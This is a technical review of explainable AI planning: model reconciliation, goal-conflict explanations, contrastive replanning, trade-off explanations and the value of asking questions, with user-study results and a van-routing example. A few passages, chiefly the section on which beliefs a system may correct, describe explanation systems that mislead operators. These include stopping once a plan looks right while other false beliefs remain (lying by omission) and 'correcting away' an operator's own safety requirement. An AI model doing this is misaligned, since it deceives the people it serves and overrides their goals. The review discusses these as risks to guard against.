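A proof that plan A is at least as good as plan C persuades only an operator who accepts the scores in it. Suppose the operator hasn't heard about roadworks on plan C's route and thinks C scores 9 on speed instead of 4. If they care about speed, they will doubt the proof, and more arguments about trade-offs won't help. The system has to correct the false belief, but usually doesn't know which false beliefs the operator has.

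### Finding the shortest correction

Planning researchers call this kind of explanation *model reconciliation*. In planning, a model of a task lists the facts at the start, the goals and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it, and effects that make facts true or false. A plan costs the sum of its actions, or infinitely much if it doesn't reach the goals. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare the model M that the system plans with and the model M_h that the person believes the system is using. An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which changes one item in M_h to match M. It is *complete* if

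C(π, M_h + E) = C*(M_h + E)

Here C(π, M_h + E) is the cost of the system's plan π in the corrected model, and C* is the minimum cost of any plan in that model. After a complete explanation, the person can no longer think of a better plan.

In one example, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A person who knows none of this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucked its arm. The person's model differs from the robot's in three places, but learning that the robot can drive only with its arm tucked is enough to explain the action.

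The shortest complete explanation can fail once the person learns more about the robot. Suppose they learn that it also needs a lowered torso to drive, but still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. They now expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, so the plan looks wrong again. If the explanation states both that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso, the plan will keep looking right whatever else the person learns from the robot's model. Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation *monotonic*.

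In eight test problems with ten differences between the two models, the shortest complete explanations needed only one to three corrections. Finding these explanations can take a long time, because the program must solve a planning problem to test each candidate. In one block-stacking problem, going from three differences to ten raised the search time from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

### One explanation for every possible picture

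The search above needs to know M_h. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, drop this assumption. They use an *annotated model*, which marks some preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals as ones the person may or may not believe in. With k such items there are 2^k possible models. Each item f has a probability p(f), and the likelihood L(m) of a model m is the product of p(f) for the items it includes and 1 − p(f) for the items it leaves out. The *robustness* of an explanation is

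R(E) = Σ L(m), summed over the possible models m in which π is optimal after the corrections E

This is the same idea as coverage, applied to beliefs about the task. A *conformant explanation* has a robustness of 1.

Multiplying the probabilities again assumes independence, but an operator who missed one road closure has probably missed others, so a calculated robustness of 0.8 could be far from the true value. A robustness of 1 avoids this problem because the explanation works in every model on the list, however likely each one is.

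The van example shows that one statement can be enough whichever picture the operator has. Suppose the operator may think C scores 9 on speed instead of 4, and may also think it scores 6 on economy instead of 5, which makes four possible pictures. The picture least favourable to the claim "A is at least as good as C" contains both mistakes, and in it C is faster than A. Once the system says that C scores 4 on speed, the least favourable picture gives C scores of 4, 4 and 6, against 8, 4 and 6 for A. The claim now holds in every picture the operator can still have, under every weighting, so the system doesn't need to mention C's economy.

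A plan with several steps can look wrong in two ways. The operator may think that a cheaper plan exists, or that the proposed plan won't work. The 2018 algorithm therefore keeps track of two extreme models:

1. Build the easiest possible model. It includes every starting fact and every fact-creating effect that the operator might believe in, and none of the uncertain preconditions, fact-removing effects or goals. Build the hardest possible model by making the opposite choices.
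2. Start with an empty explanation, and always examine the cheapest candidate that remains.
3. Check whether the system's plan is the cheapest plan in the easiest model and also reaches the goals in the hardest. If it passes both checks, stop.
4. Otherwise, look at each remaining difference between the system's model and either extreme. For each one, create a new candidate that applies this correction to both extremes, and go back to step 2.

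The test in step 3 is sufficient because any plan that works in one of the possible models also works in the easiest one. No model can therefore contain a better plan than the easiest model's optimal plan. If the system's plan is optimal in the easiest model, no operator on the list can think of a better one. If it also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, so it is optimal in all of them.

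The test is also no stricter than necessary. The two extremes are among the 2^k models, so every conformant explanation has to pass it. An explanation can still be longer than necessary if some of those models are combinations that nobody believes. This happens when the system merges several listeners into one annotated model, as Sreedharan and colleagues propose, by marking anything that only some of them believe as uncertain. Suppose a shortcut uses two roads, both closed. One depot manager thinks only the first is open, and another thinks only the second is. Neither expects the van to take the shortcut. But the easiest merged model has both roads open, so the system adds a correction that neither manager needed.

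The guarantee also covers only the errors listed in the annotations. These allow for uncertain preconditions, effects, facts and goals, but each action has one fixed cost, and the argument for the test depends on that. The method therefore does not cover an operator who misjudges how long a road takes to travel. A system that knows only the names of the actions could mark every fact as a possible precondition and effect of each action. The list would then leave out very little, but the explanation could grow to include most of the model.

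### Four unknown facts in a search-and-rescue mission

In the 2018 paper's main example, a robot is inside a damaged building and a commander is outside with an old map. The robot is at point P1 and must collect data at P5. It knows that the commander may be wrong about four things: whether the path from P1 to P9 is usable, whether the path from P4 to P5 is usable, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs its hands to clear rubble. That makes sixteen possible models.

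The conformant explanation contains three corrections. The robot can't use its hands, it needs its hands to clear a passage, and the path from P1 to P9 isn't clear. Together they rule out a route through P9, even one where the robot clears the way itself. The path from P4 to P5 doesn't appear, so whatever the commander believes about it, the plan remains the best one. (The paper is inconsistent about P9. It describes the commander as wrongly thinking the path unusable, yet the explanation tells her that it isn't clear.)

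The commander already knew that clearing rubble requires hands, so she didn't need the second correction. The robot had to include it because some of the sixteen possible commanders didn't know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such statements can annoy people and reduce their trust. One remedy is to give corrections about uncertain items a larger penalty in the search, so that it selects corrections of errors the person definitely has where possible. Sometimes no explanation can be built using only those corrections, and the system then has to ask the person.

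### Asking before correcting

A *conditional explanation* is a set of instructions for choosing the next question or correction based on what the system knows about the operator. Each answer settles one uncertain item and so halves the number of possible models. For example, the robot might ask whether the commander knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. If she does, the plan may already be optimal in every remaining model, and the robot doesn't need to explain anything else.

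A standard search would miss this opportunity. It values a question by adding up the costs of both possible answers. Suppose the question costs 1, "yes" leaves nothing to explain and "no" leaves three corrections. The total is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, which is more than the 3 for giving the corrections straight away, so the system never asks. The 2018 algorithm gives less weight to the more expensive answer:

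value of the two answers = min(h1, h2) + γ · max(h1, h2)

Here h1 and h2 are the estimated costs after each answer, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4, the question's total cost is 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and the system asks it. However, the search no longer guarantees the lowest-cost conditional explanation. The formula also leaves out how likely each answer is, which affects whether a question is worth asking.

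The robot stops explaining as soon as its plan looks right to the commander, even if she still has other false beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission. The omission seems acceptable for a delivery route, but a rescue commander may act on her remaining false beliefs an hour later, so the system should also correct those that could affect her next decisions.

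The *anytime* variant saves computing time by guessing what the operator believes about each uncertain item while it follows one line of corrections as far as it can. When the plan is optimal in every remaining model, it asks the operator whether the guesses were right. If some were wrong, it discards the possibilities that the answers rule out and continues. The first explanation it finds may be far from the shortest.

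### Length and run time

In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues tested all three methods on 30 problems, ten from each of three planning-competition domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating rovers. They created each simulated person by deleting five random items from the system's model, then marked three more as uncertain. Averages and medians over the 30 problems follow.

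| Method | Average corrections | Average questions | Median run time | Longest run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 3.7 | 0 | 114 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Conditional | 3.0 | 1.6 | 229 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Anytime | 2.7 | 2.0 | 21 seconds | 29 seconds |

Nearly half of the conformant method's corrections concerned uncertain items, so the person might already have known them. Asking questions reduces the number of corrections but makes the conversation longer. With questions included, the conditional method needs 4.6 exchanges on average, compared with 3.7 for the conformant method. If questions and statements are equally tiring, it may be better to give a correction that might be unnecessary than to ask first.

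Two of the rover results are odd. The conditional search produced an explanation with no questions and one correction, while the conformant search produced one with two corrections. An explanation that needs no questions is itself conformant, so the conformant search should have found the shorter one.

Using the two extreme models saves time. With sixteen possible models, finding one conformant explanation took 292 seconds, while computing a separate shortest explanation for each model took 936 seconds. Separate explanations might also contradict one another. But nearly five minutes is a long wait for an answer to "why this route?" The tests also always included the simulated person's real model among the possible ones. The article's studies with people used only explanations for someone whose picture of the task was known, so they don't show how people react to conformant or conditional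 explanations.

Checking that the plan is optimal takes most of the computation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuously changing quantities such as fuel level, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. The test in step 3 is therefore not generally available for these systems.

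The system can avoid the problem when the operator asks a narrower question, such as "why not the bridge?" It then only has to show that its own plan works and that the bridge route fails or is worse. If it is unsure how the operator pictures the task, it can check its own plan in the hardest model the operator might have and the bridge route in the easiest, without looking for the best plan in either. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) examines how such "why not" explanations are logically connected to corrections to a person's model. A system that answers only about the bridge may have to answer again about the tunnel, but many operators have just one alternative in mind.

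### Uncertain beliefs and unfamiliar words

Planning models treat each belief as simply present or absent. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, write the person's beliefs as logical statements with weights instead. The probability of a possible state of the world ω is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the statements that are true in ω)

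An explanation consists of statements ε⁺ for the person to accept and statements ε⁻ for them to give up. Accepting ε⁺ must make the conclusion more probable for the person, and supposing ε⁻ is false must make ε⁺ more probable.

One of their abstract examples could apply to the van. The operator believes that there is a football match today and that the ring road closes on match days, each with a weight of 2, and gives the van a 50% chance of arriving on time. The system knows that the ring road is open and that the van arrives on time if it is. Together, these two statements imply that the van will arrive on time, but the operator gives them a joint probability of only about 10%. If the operator supposes that the match-day rule is false, the joint probability rises to 50%. A good explanation therefore includes both the fact that the ring road is open and the fact that it no longer closes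 for matches.

To rank explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues measure their gain:

G = log₂[P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂[P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)]

where φ is the conclusion. In the example, the gain is 1 from the first part and about 2.4 from the second. They then add a bonus for statements that were already likely.

This is a weaker requirement than robustness of 1, since raising the operator's confidence from 50% to 51% qualifies as an explanation. The weights also represent both how sure the person is and how sure the system is about the person. A figure of 50% could describe one hesitant operator or an even mix of firm believers and firm doubters. An average gain is weak evidence that the explanation worked for the doubters, whereas a conformant explanation has to work for them too.

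With a 500-second limit, the method solved 24 to 28 of about 37 planning problems, depending on how much of the simulated person's knowledge the experimenters had removed. Vasileiou and colleagues leave for future work the question of where a real operator's weights would come from.

An operator may also not know the terms the system uses in its explanations. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) assumes that the system knows which task-specific terms the person understands, even if it knows little about what they believe. Suppose an explanation contains four statements: the hill road is steep, it is freezing, the traction index is low when it is freezing, and the van must avoid a steep road when the traction index is low. For an operator who has never heard of a traction index, the system can replace the last two statements with one, that the van must avoid a steep road when it is freezing.

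This uses an operation called *forgetting*. The program combines every pair of statements in which the unwanted term would cancel out, keeps the results, and deletes the statements that mention the term. Any conclusion that doesn't involve the term still follows, so the shorter explanation is just as sound. PLEASE takes ordinary explanations one at a time and tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the explanation is below a length limit. In one test it cut 85 statements to 68, which is still far too many to read.

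Vasileiou and Yeoh also tested the idea on 120 people, who watched an imaginary robot move around a grid. The experimenters replaced some words in the robot's explanation with Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of the participants received an explanation that used only the terms they knew. Among participants who knew two terms, this explanation scored 4.45 out of 5 for helping them understand the robot, compared with 2.60 for the standard explanation. Among those who knew three terms, the advantage was significant on only three of seven questions. The ratings measure how well participants felt they understood, and the experimenters did not test their actual understanding.

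PLEASE can work with an empty list of beliefs, but that protects only against missing knowledge. If the operator firmly believes that the hill road is flat and the system has no record of that belief, nothing would lead the program to retract it. The conformant method would handle the mistake, but only if someone had put it on the list.

### Learning what confuses people

Several projects try to get the information from people's reactions instead of having someone draw up that list. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a new warehouse employee who is puzzled because a robot sometimes visits its docking station. The robot may need to recharge, or it may be carrying a fragile box that needs a quality check. Telling the employee that the station recharges robots won't help if they think the battery is full. In the paper's method, observers see various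 messages and then label single steps as understandable or not. A program trained on these labels predicts the labels for other messages, and can then be used to look for a small set of messages that makes the robot's behaviour understandable. This works only if the new employee thinks roughly as the earlier observers did.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows its user's mental model, since users would find it cumbersome to supply one. Instead, a language model predicts from the user's question where their picture differs from the robot's. An explanation based only on that prediction still depends on a single guess about the operator. It would be safer to have the language model suggest possible misunderstandings, add them all to the annotated model, and then search for an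 explanation that works for every combination. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) also avoids relying on one guess, by keeping a probability distribution over possible models of the person and updating it by Bayes' rule as the person and the system exchange arguments.

### Which beliefs a system may correct

M_h is the model the operator believes the *system* is using, so it includes the goal they believe the system is pursuing. Correcting a mistake about that goal is legitimate. If the operator thinks the system considers only economy, "I gave speed, safety and economy equal weight" is a true statement about the system and helps the operator understand why the system recommended A.

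An explanation can be complete by the formal definition even when the plan is wrong for the operator. Take again the operator with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for whom A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 6.2. After hearing that the system used equal weights, this operator agrees that A is the best plan *for that objective*, so the explanation is complete. But the operator hasn't made a mistake in objecting to A. The system should treat the objection as evidence about the operator's weights and recommend B.

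The algorithms can't distinguish by themselves between what the operator thinks the system wants and what the operator wants, because an entry such as "goal: safety of at least 5" looks the same in both cases. Suppose a developer fills M_h with the operator's own goals because no other estimate is available. Plan A breaks the safety floor, so it isn't optimal in M_h. Deleting the floor, a single correction, makes it optimal. The search would then return "there is no safety floor" as the shortest complete explanation, with a robustness of 1. The logical version has the same problem because it treats any of the person's statements that conflict with the system's knowledge as false.

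In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the person's own task and goals, which a system must estimate to anticipate their needs, from the person's model of the system, which it must estimate to make itself understandable. They also warn that a system able to change people's mental models could use this ability to deceive them. A practical safeguard would be to store three things separately: facts about the world, facts about the system's objective, and the operator's wishes. The search would be allowed to change only the first two. Action costs need particular care because a planning model combines a fact and a wish in one number. For example, the system may correct the operator's belief about how many minutes a bridge saves, but the operator decides whether that time is worth the toll.

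The system may be wrong even about facts. The correction methods treat its model as true, though the 2021 article acknowledges that it might not be. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the human nor the robot starts with a complete picture, and lets either prompt a correction in ordinary language. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) works out the current state of the task from several sources, records where each fact came from and flags disagreements, without modelling the recipient's beliefs. With such a record, the system could tell the operator that C's speed score of 4 is based on last week's notice about roadworks. If the operator drove down that road this morning and the roadworks were gone, the system's score needs correcting.

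## Showing which goals and limits cannot be met together

An operator who has every fact right can still have goals that cannot be met together. If the van's operator wants a score of at least 6 on both speed and safety, no plan meets both goals. The operator has to accept either a speed score of 5 or a safety score of 4, and the system can show this without knowing which goal matters more to them.

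With three plans, anyone can see from the table which goals and limits cannot be met together. A planner that builds routes step by step may have millions of possible plans, and it never lists them all. For such systems, *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing the space of possible plans instead of justifying the one the planner picked. The paper deals with *oversubscription planning*, where there is too little fuel, time or money to achieve every goal. Its explanations take the form "any plan that achieves these goals must give up at least one of those." Such a statement is about outcomes, so it holds for every operator.

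### Minimal conflicts

Suppose the van has 10 units of fuel and four possible deliveries, a, b, c and d, which use 4, 5, 6 and 3 units. Each is a separate trip from the depot, so the total fuel needed is the sum of these amounts. Deliveries b and c together need 11 units, so the van can't make both. It has enough fuel for any other pair, but not for any three deliveries.

A goal conflict is a *minimal conflict* if dropping any one of its goals makes the rest achievable. Here the minimal conflicts are {b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, which need 11, 12 and 13 units. The set {a, b, c} is also impossible, but it isn't minimal, because b and c conflict even without a. A set of deliveries is possible exactly when it contains none of the three minimal conflicts.

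*Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the method, shows how to use the conflicts to answer an operator's questions. When an operator asks why the current plan leaves out a set of goals Q, the system takes each minimal conflict that contains only goals from Q and goals the plan already achieves, and removes the goals in Q from it. It then discards any remaining set that contains another. To get Q, the operator has to give up at least one goal from each set that is left. For a plan that delivers a and b, this gives the following answers.

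| Question | What remains of the conflicts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why not c? | {b} | You would have to give up b. |
| Why not d? | {a, b} | You would have to give up a or b. |
| Why not c and d? | {a} and {b} | You would have to give up both a and b. |

If the operator asks for b and c together, removing Q from the conflict {b, c} leaves nothing, so the system answers that no plan achieves both, whatever else the operator gives up. If no conflict applies, the plan can include the extra goals without giving up any others. The planner doesn't add them unless asked, because Eifler does not assume that achieving more goals is always better.

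Goals can also describe how a plan works. In one example from the 2020 paper, two trucks are available to deliver three packages, and a user asks why the plan doesn't avoid a road with heavy traffic. The answer is that a single truck can't deliver all the packages without that road. A user who doesn't mind using both trucks can avoid it.

### How a planner finds the conflicts

Twenty goals have more than a million combinations, and testing whether a plan can achieve any one of them is a planning problem in itself. A system can skip some of these tests because a plan that achieves a set of goals also achieves every part of that set, and adding goals to a set that no plan can achieve won't make it achievable.

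*Systematic weakening* starts with all the goals and removes one at a time until the rest are achievable. In the fuel example, it tests the full set, the four sets of three and the six pairs. It can then stop, because each delivery is part of at least one pair that the fuel allows. *Systematic strengthening* starts with no goals and adds one at a time until the set becomes impossible. In this example, weakening needs 11 tests and strengthening needs 13. Weakening tends to need fewer tests when large sets are achievable, but proving that no plan exists is often harder than finding one, which favours strengthening.

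Eifler's thesis adds a method that searches only once. It explores the situations the van can reach within its budget, records which goals each one achieves, and skips any situation that can't lead to a new combination. The search finds that the largest combinations that fit the budget are {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. They leave out {c, d}, {b, d}, {b, c}, {a, c} and {a, b}, respectively. A set of goals is impossible exactly when it shares at least one goal with every left-out set, because otherwise it would fit inside one of the achievable combinations. The minimal conflicts are the smallest sets that share a goal with every left-out set.

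Each left-out set is a *minimal correction set*, meaning that dropping all the goals in it makes the remaining goals achievable together, but dropping only some of them does not. Conflicts show the operator why the van can't make all four deliveries, and correction sets list the choices of which goals to drop.

Eifler and colleagues tested weakening and strengthening on 1,517 benchmark tasks, allowing 30 minutes for each. When the budget was a quarter of the smallest amount known to be enough for all the goals, the best version found every conflict in 1,026 tasks. With three quarters of that amount, it did so in 580. A planner that only had to find the best set of achievable goals solved 1,088 and 705 tasks respectively. On these benchmarks, finding every conflict was therefore not much harder than finding one optimal plan. If finding every conflict takes too long, the system can wait for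 a question, treat the goals in it as fixed, and search only for the conflicts that involve them.

### "You would need one more unit"

An operator who hears that b and c conflict will often ask why. A useful answer gives the smallest change that would remove the conflict, here one more unit of fuel. The table shows what happens as the fuel budget grows.

| Fuel | Largest combinations that fit | Minimal conflicts |
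|---|---|---|
| 10 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d} | {b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} |
| 11 | any two deliveries | any three deliveries |
| 12 | {a, b, d}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {c, d} | {a, b, c}, {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} |

The system looks up the first row in which the goals can be met together. Deliveries b and c together need one more unit, and a, b and d need two more. Adding an eleventh unit raises the number of minimal conflicts from three to four, even though the operator can now do more. The number of conflicts is a poor measure of how tight a budget is, because conflicts involve more goals as limits loosen, and a conflict among more goals is a weaker restriction.

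At 11 units, one sentence can summarize all four conflicts: "Any two deliveries fit, but no three do." Eifler and colleagues found the same pattern in the card game Freecell, where a planner with a limited number of moves could finish any two of the four suits but no three. They left finding such summaries automatically to later work.

In the thesis, a *relaxation* is a version of the task that allows every plan the original allows, with the same results, and possibly others. The system starts from a list of relaxations and reports the least relaxed ones in which the conflict disappears. There can be several; for example, b and c might fit with one more unit of fuel, or with a deadline an hour later, which leaves time for a slower road that uses less fuel. Neither change includes the other, so the system reports both, without assuming whether fuel or time is easier for the operator to find.

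Someone has to choose the list of changes to try, and it should contain changes that people can make, in fairly small steps. If the system tries only budgets of 10, 15 and 20 units, it finds that b and c fit within 15. It can then correctly report that five more units would be enough, but not that five more are needed, because a smaller increase would also work.

Repeating the whole search for every budget wastes effort, because the van can do everything with 11 units that it can do with 10. One of Eifler's algorithms passes the achievable combinations on to the next budget and searches only for new ones. Another saves the situations that lay just beyond the old limit and continues from there. A third approach turns the limits into goals, such as "use at most 10 units", so that {b, c, at most 10 units} becomes a conflict like any other. A safety rule that the operator might have can be added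 as a goal in the same way. The system can then show what would have to be given up to follow the rule, even if it doesn't know whether the operator has that rule.

### Asking for a particular alternative

When an operator asks about a particular alternative, the system can also try it out, as Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) propose in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Their system turns "why A rather than B?" into a constraint that imposes B. It then runs the planner again with that constraint and shows the new plan next to the old one. The constraint can force or forbid an action, change the order of two actions, or move an action to another time. The operator can then question the new plan, which adds another constraint.

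To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants three animated plans and collected 168 questions. They classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive. This definition was generous, since it included 75 questions about why an action was in the plan rather than not, and participants often left the "rather than not" unstated. Another 35 asked why the plan used one action instead of another. One participant asked why a boy in a river-crossing puzzle had swapped places with a fisherman, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

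The planner doesn't need the operator's objective for this, since the operator can judge the new plan. Krarup and colleagues do compare the plans by the planner's own measure, such as total time, and recommend acknowledging when the operator's suggestion turns out better. In their tests, randomly generated questions often led to better plans, because the planner had not found the best one at first. Even with twelve added constraints, the planner still found a plan within five minutes in 20 of 30 test problems.

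A single alternative can be misleading, however. Suppose the van's plan is to deliver a and b, and the operator asks, "Why not c?" Deliveries a and c fit exactly, so only b has to be dropped. But a planner that has to include c and one other delivery, and tries to save fuel, returns c and d, from which the operator could conclude that adding c means giving up both a and b. Eifler and colleagues object more generally that two plans can differ in ways unrelated to the question, whereas a conflict holds for every plan that includes c. Still, replanning gives the operator a complete plan to inspect, and it works even if nobody has listed the goals. A system can use the conflicts to show what must be given up for c, and replanning to show one way of fitting it in.

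### What each alternative gains and loses

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains choices between objectives that can be met to different degrees. This allows for trade-offs such as "a little slower but much safer", which goals can't express. In the paper's example, a robot crossing a building tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. For each objective, the method looks for a plan that does better on that objective by at least a set amount. It considers only *Pareto-optimal* plans, which can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The explanation states how much the alternative would gain on that objective and lose on the others, and that the robot rejected it because the gain was not worth the loss. If no plan does better on an objective, the explanation states that too.

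For the van's plan A, the explanation would be: "Plan B would be 3 points safer, but 3 points slower and 1 point less economical. I decided that the extra safety was not worth it. No plan is faster or more economical than A." The first and last sentences are true for every operator. The second depends on how the system weighted the three goals, so a system that assumed equal weights should say so and ask the operator whether 3 points of safety are worth the loss in speed and economy.

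The system's weights also affect which alternatives the operator sees, because the method picks the safer plan that scores best on the *other* objectives. Suppose the earlier plan D (6 on speed, 5 on safety, 5 on economy) is also available, and one extra point of safety is enough for a plan to qualify. D scores higher than B with equal weights on speed and economy, so the explanation mentions only D. The operator with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 values both A and D at 5.2, so they see no reason to object and never hear about B, which they would value at 6.2. Requiring a larger safety improvement would fix this case, but Sukkerd and colleagues leave the right amount to be set for each application. Showing all the Pareto-optimal plans is safer when there are few of them.

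Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations with 106 people recruited online, of whom 99 gave valid answers. Each participant was given a price for every second of travel, every collision and every intrusion, and judged whether each of three proposed routes was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with priorities that differed from the participant's. All participants saw the route and its predicted results, and 50 of the 99 also saw the explanation.

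The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies that the chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the participant's priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. Confidence rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (d = 0.43, a medium effect). The effect on a combined score for correctness and confidence was somewhat larger (d = 0.62).

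Participants were wrong more often when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, but they were no less confident. An operator's confidence is therefore a weak sign that the system has guessed their objective correctly. Participants could also calculate the answer from a list of exact prices, which most operators don't have, so the task was easier than the real one in this respect.

### Whether conflict explanations lead to better choices

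In a larger study, Eifler had people choose goals for a planner in three settings: a parent's afternoon of errands, package deliveries by truck, and a Mars rover mission. Each goal was worth a number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, as would be the case if the operator's objective were unknown. In each setting, one group could ask why a plan missed a goal or why no plan existed, and the other group could not. Each group had 50 people, except the errands group with explanations, which had 70.

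People with explanations scored higher on average in all three settings. For the errands, the difference was statistically significant throughout the half hour available. For the trucks, it became significant after 15 minutes, when the group without explanations began improving more slowly. For the rover, it was never significant (p = 0.88 at the end). Eifler reports p-values without standardized effect sizes, so the benefit is hard to compare with the one Sukkerd and colleagues found.

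The comparison may also favour the explanations, because the exclusions probably removed more of the less engaged participants from the group that could ask questions. Eifler excluded 31 of the 139 people recruited for that group, including those who never asked a question, but only 5 of the 92 in the other group. However, when Eifler asked people in the second group what explanations they would have liked, 16% of their answers described goal conflicts, which they had never seen. Another 14% were questions about the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. Showing goal conflicts doesn't answer those questions, so a system also needs the corrections described in the previous section.

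Recent work adds a language model so that people can ask questions in their own words. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses one to identify the type of question and the goals it concerns. A planner then computes the conflicts and correction sets, and the language model puts the result into words. Operators can also ask "how" questions. If the van's plan covers a and b, and the operator asks how to fit in c, the answer from the correction sets is to drop b.

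Their study compared this interface with one that offered fixed questions and template answers. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals with 224 minimal conflicts. Those with the language model scored an average of 20.8 points out of a possible 27, and those with the templates scored 20.5. The difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Participants rated the language model's explanations as more helpful. Those who asked it more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this may be because more motivated people both ask more questions and score higher.

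The language model identified the type of question and the goals correctly in 91 of 100 sampled cases. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct, so a guarantee about the computed conflicts might not hold for the summaries. If the model shortened the conflict {a, b, d} to "a and d don't go together", the operator would wrongly rule out making both deliveries, which together need only 7 of the 10 units. A program can easily check for this by comparing the goals named in the answer with the sets that the planner computed.

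### When there are too many conflicts, or too few goals

The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If twenty deliveries each use the same amount of fuel and the van has enough for nine, every set of ten deliveries is a minimal conflict, and there are 184,756 such sets. In the 2020 benchmarks, the largest number for a single task was 3,060. Questions about particular goals shorten the list. In the delivery example, the statement "any nine fit, but no ten do" could replace the whole list, but real conflicts are rarely so regular. Choosing the most relevant conflicts would require a ranking of the goals, which Eifler leaves out because the operator's preferences may still be forming.

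The list of goals may also be incomplete. Suppose the operator gives up b for c, and the new plan brings the van back at two o'clock instead of noon. If nobody listed "back by noon" as a goal, the explanation left out the later return, though its claim that b and c conflict is still true. Adding the missing goal later doesn't make earlier claims of conflict false, because a new goal can create conflicts but can't remove any. This is an advantage over comparison claims, which can become false when someone adds an attribute, as happened with quietness for plans A and C.

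The conflicts depend on which limits the system treats as fixed. If the operator can refuel on the way, b and c don't conflict. A limit the operator might be able to change therefore belongs among the goals or the relaxations. Eifler also studied how a program could learn missing goals from example plans that a user rates as good or bad, but tested this only with simulated users.

### When the planner cannot prove that a plan is impossible

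A plan proves that the goals it achieves can be met together, but a planner may fail to find one only because it ran out of time. Even in the simplest form of planning, deciding whether a set of goals is achievable is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With numeric quantities, the problem can be undecidable, as is optimal planning for hybrid systems. Krarup and colleagues therefore report only that the planner failed to find a plan, and let the operator interpret the failure.

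A search that stops early can produce false conflicts. Suppose deliveries a and c can both be made, but only by using the whole tank, and the planner has found every feasible pair except this one. If the system derives conflicts from this incomplete list, it will wrongly include {a, c} and tell an operator who asks for c that they must give up a as well as b. The system should distinguish between having a plan, having a proof that none exists, and having neither. In the third case, it can report, "I haven't found a way to deliver both a and c", and offer to keep searching.

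## What to do when no single explanation fits every operator

The choice between A and B depends on how the operator weighs speed against safety, so an operator can know every score and every goal conflict and still not know which to take. A system that doesn't know those weights can ask about them, give an explanation with branches ("if safety matters more to you than speed, B"), or make one recommendation and say under what conditions it holds.

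### What a question is worth

The value of a question is how much better the final choice turns out, on average, if the system hears the answer before it makes a recommendation. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the standard formula for this *expected value of information*:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) · EU*(after r) − EU*(now), summed over the possible answers r

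EU* is the expected value of the best recommendation, given what the system knows at that point.

Suppose all weightings are equally likely, and measure every gain against always choosing B. A is better than B by 1/3 of a point on average, so a system that doesn't ask recommends A and gains 1/3. If the system first asks whether speed matters at least as much as safety, the answer is "yes" for half of the weightings. A is better by 4/3 on average in that half, so the system recommends A. For the rest, B is better by 2/3 on average, so the system recommends B and gains 0. The expected gain is 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 2/3, so asking adds 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, before subtracting the burden of asking.

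Knowing the exact weights would be worth 3/8 of a point, so this one question provides eight ninths of the most that questioning could gain. After a "no", A is still better for a quarter of the remaining weightings, but only by 1/3 of a point on average, so even a perfect second question would be worth only 1/12 of a point. If each question takes the operator time and effort equivalent to 0.1 points, the system should ask only the first.

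*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. The model estimates what the user might want, simulates the answers to several possible questions, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking from the value of each question. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. In the paper's tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same doubt justified more questions in diagnosis. Across guessing games, diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

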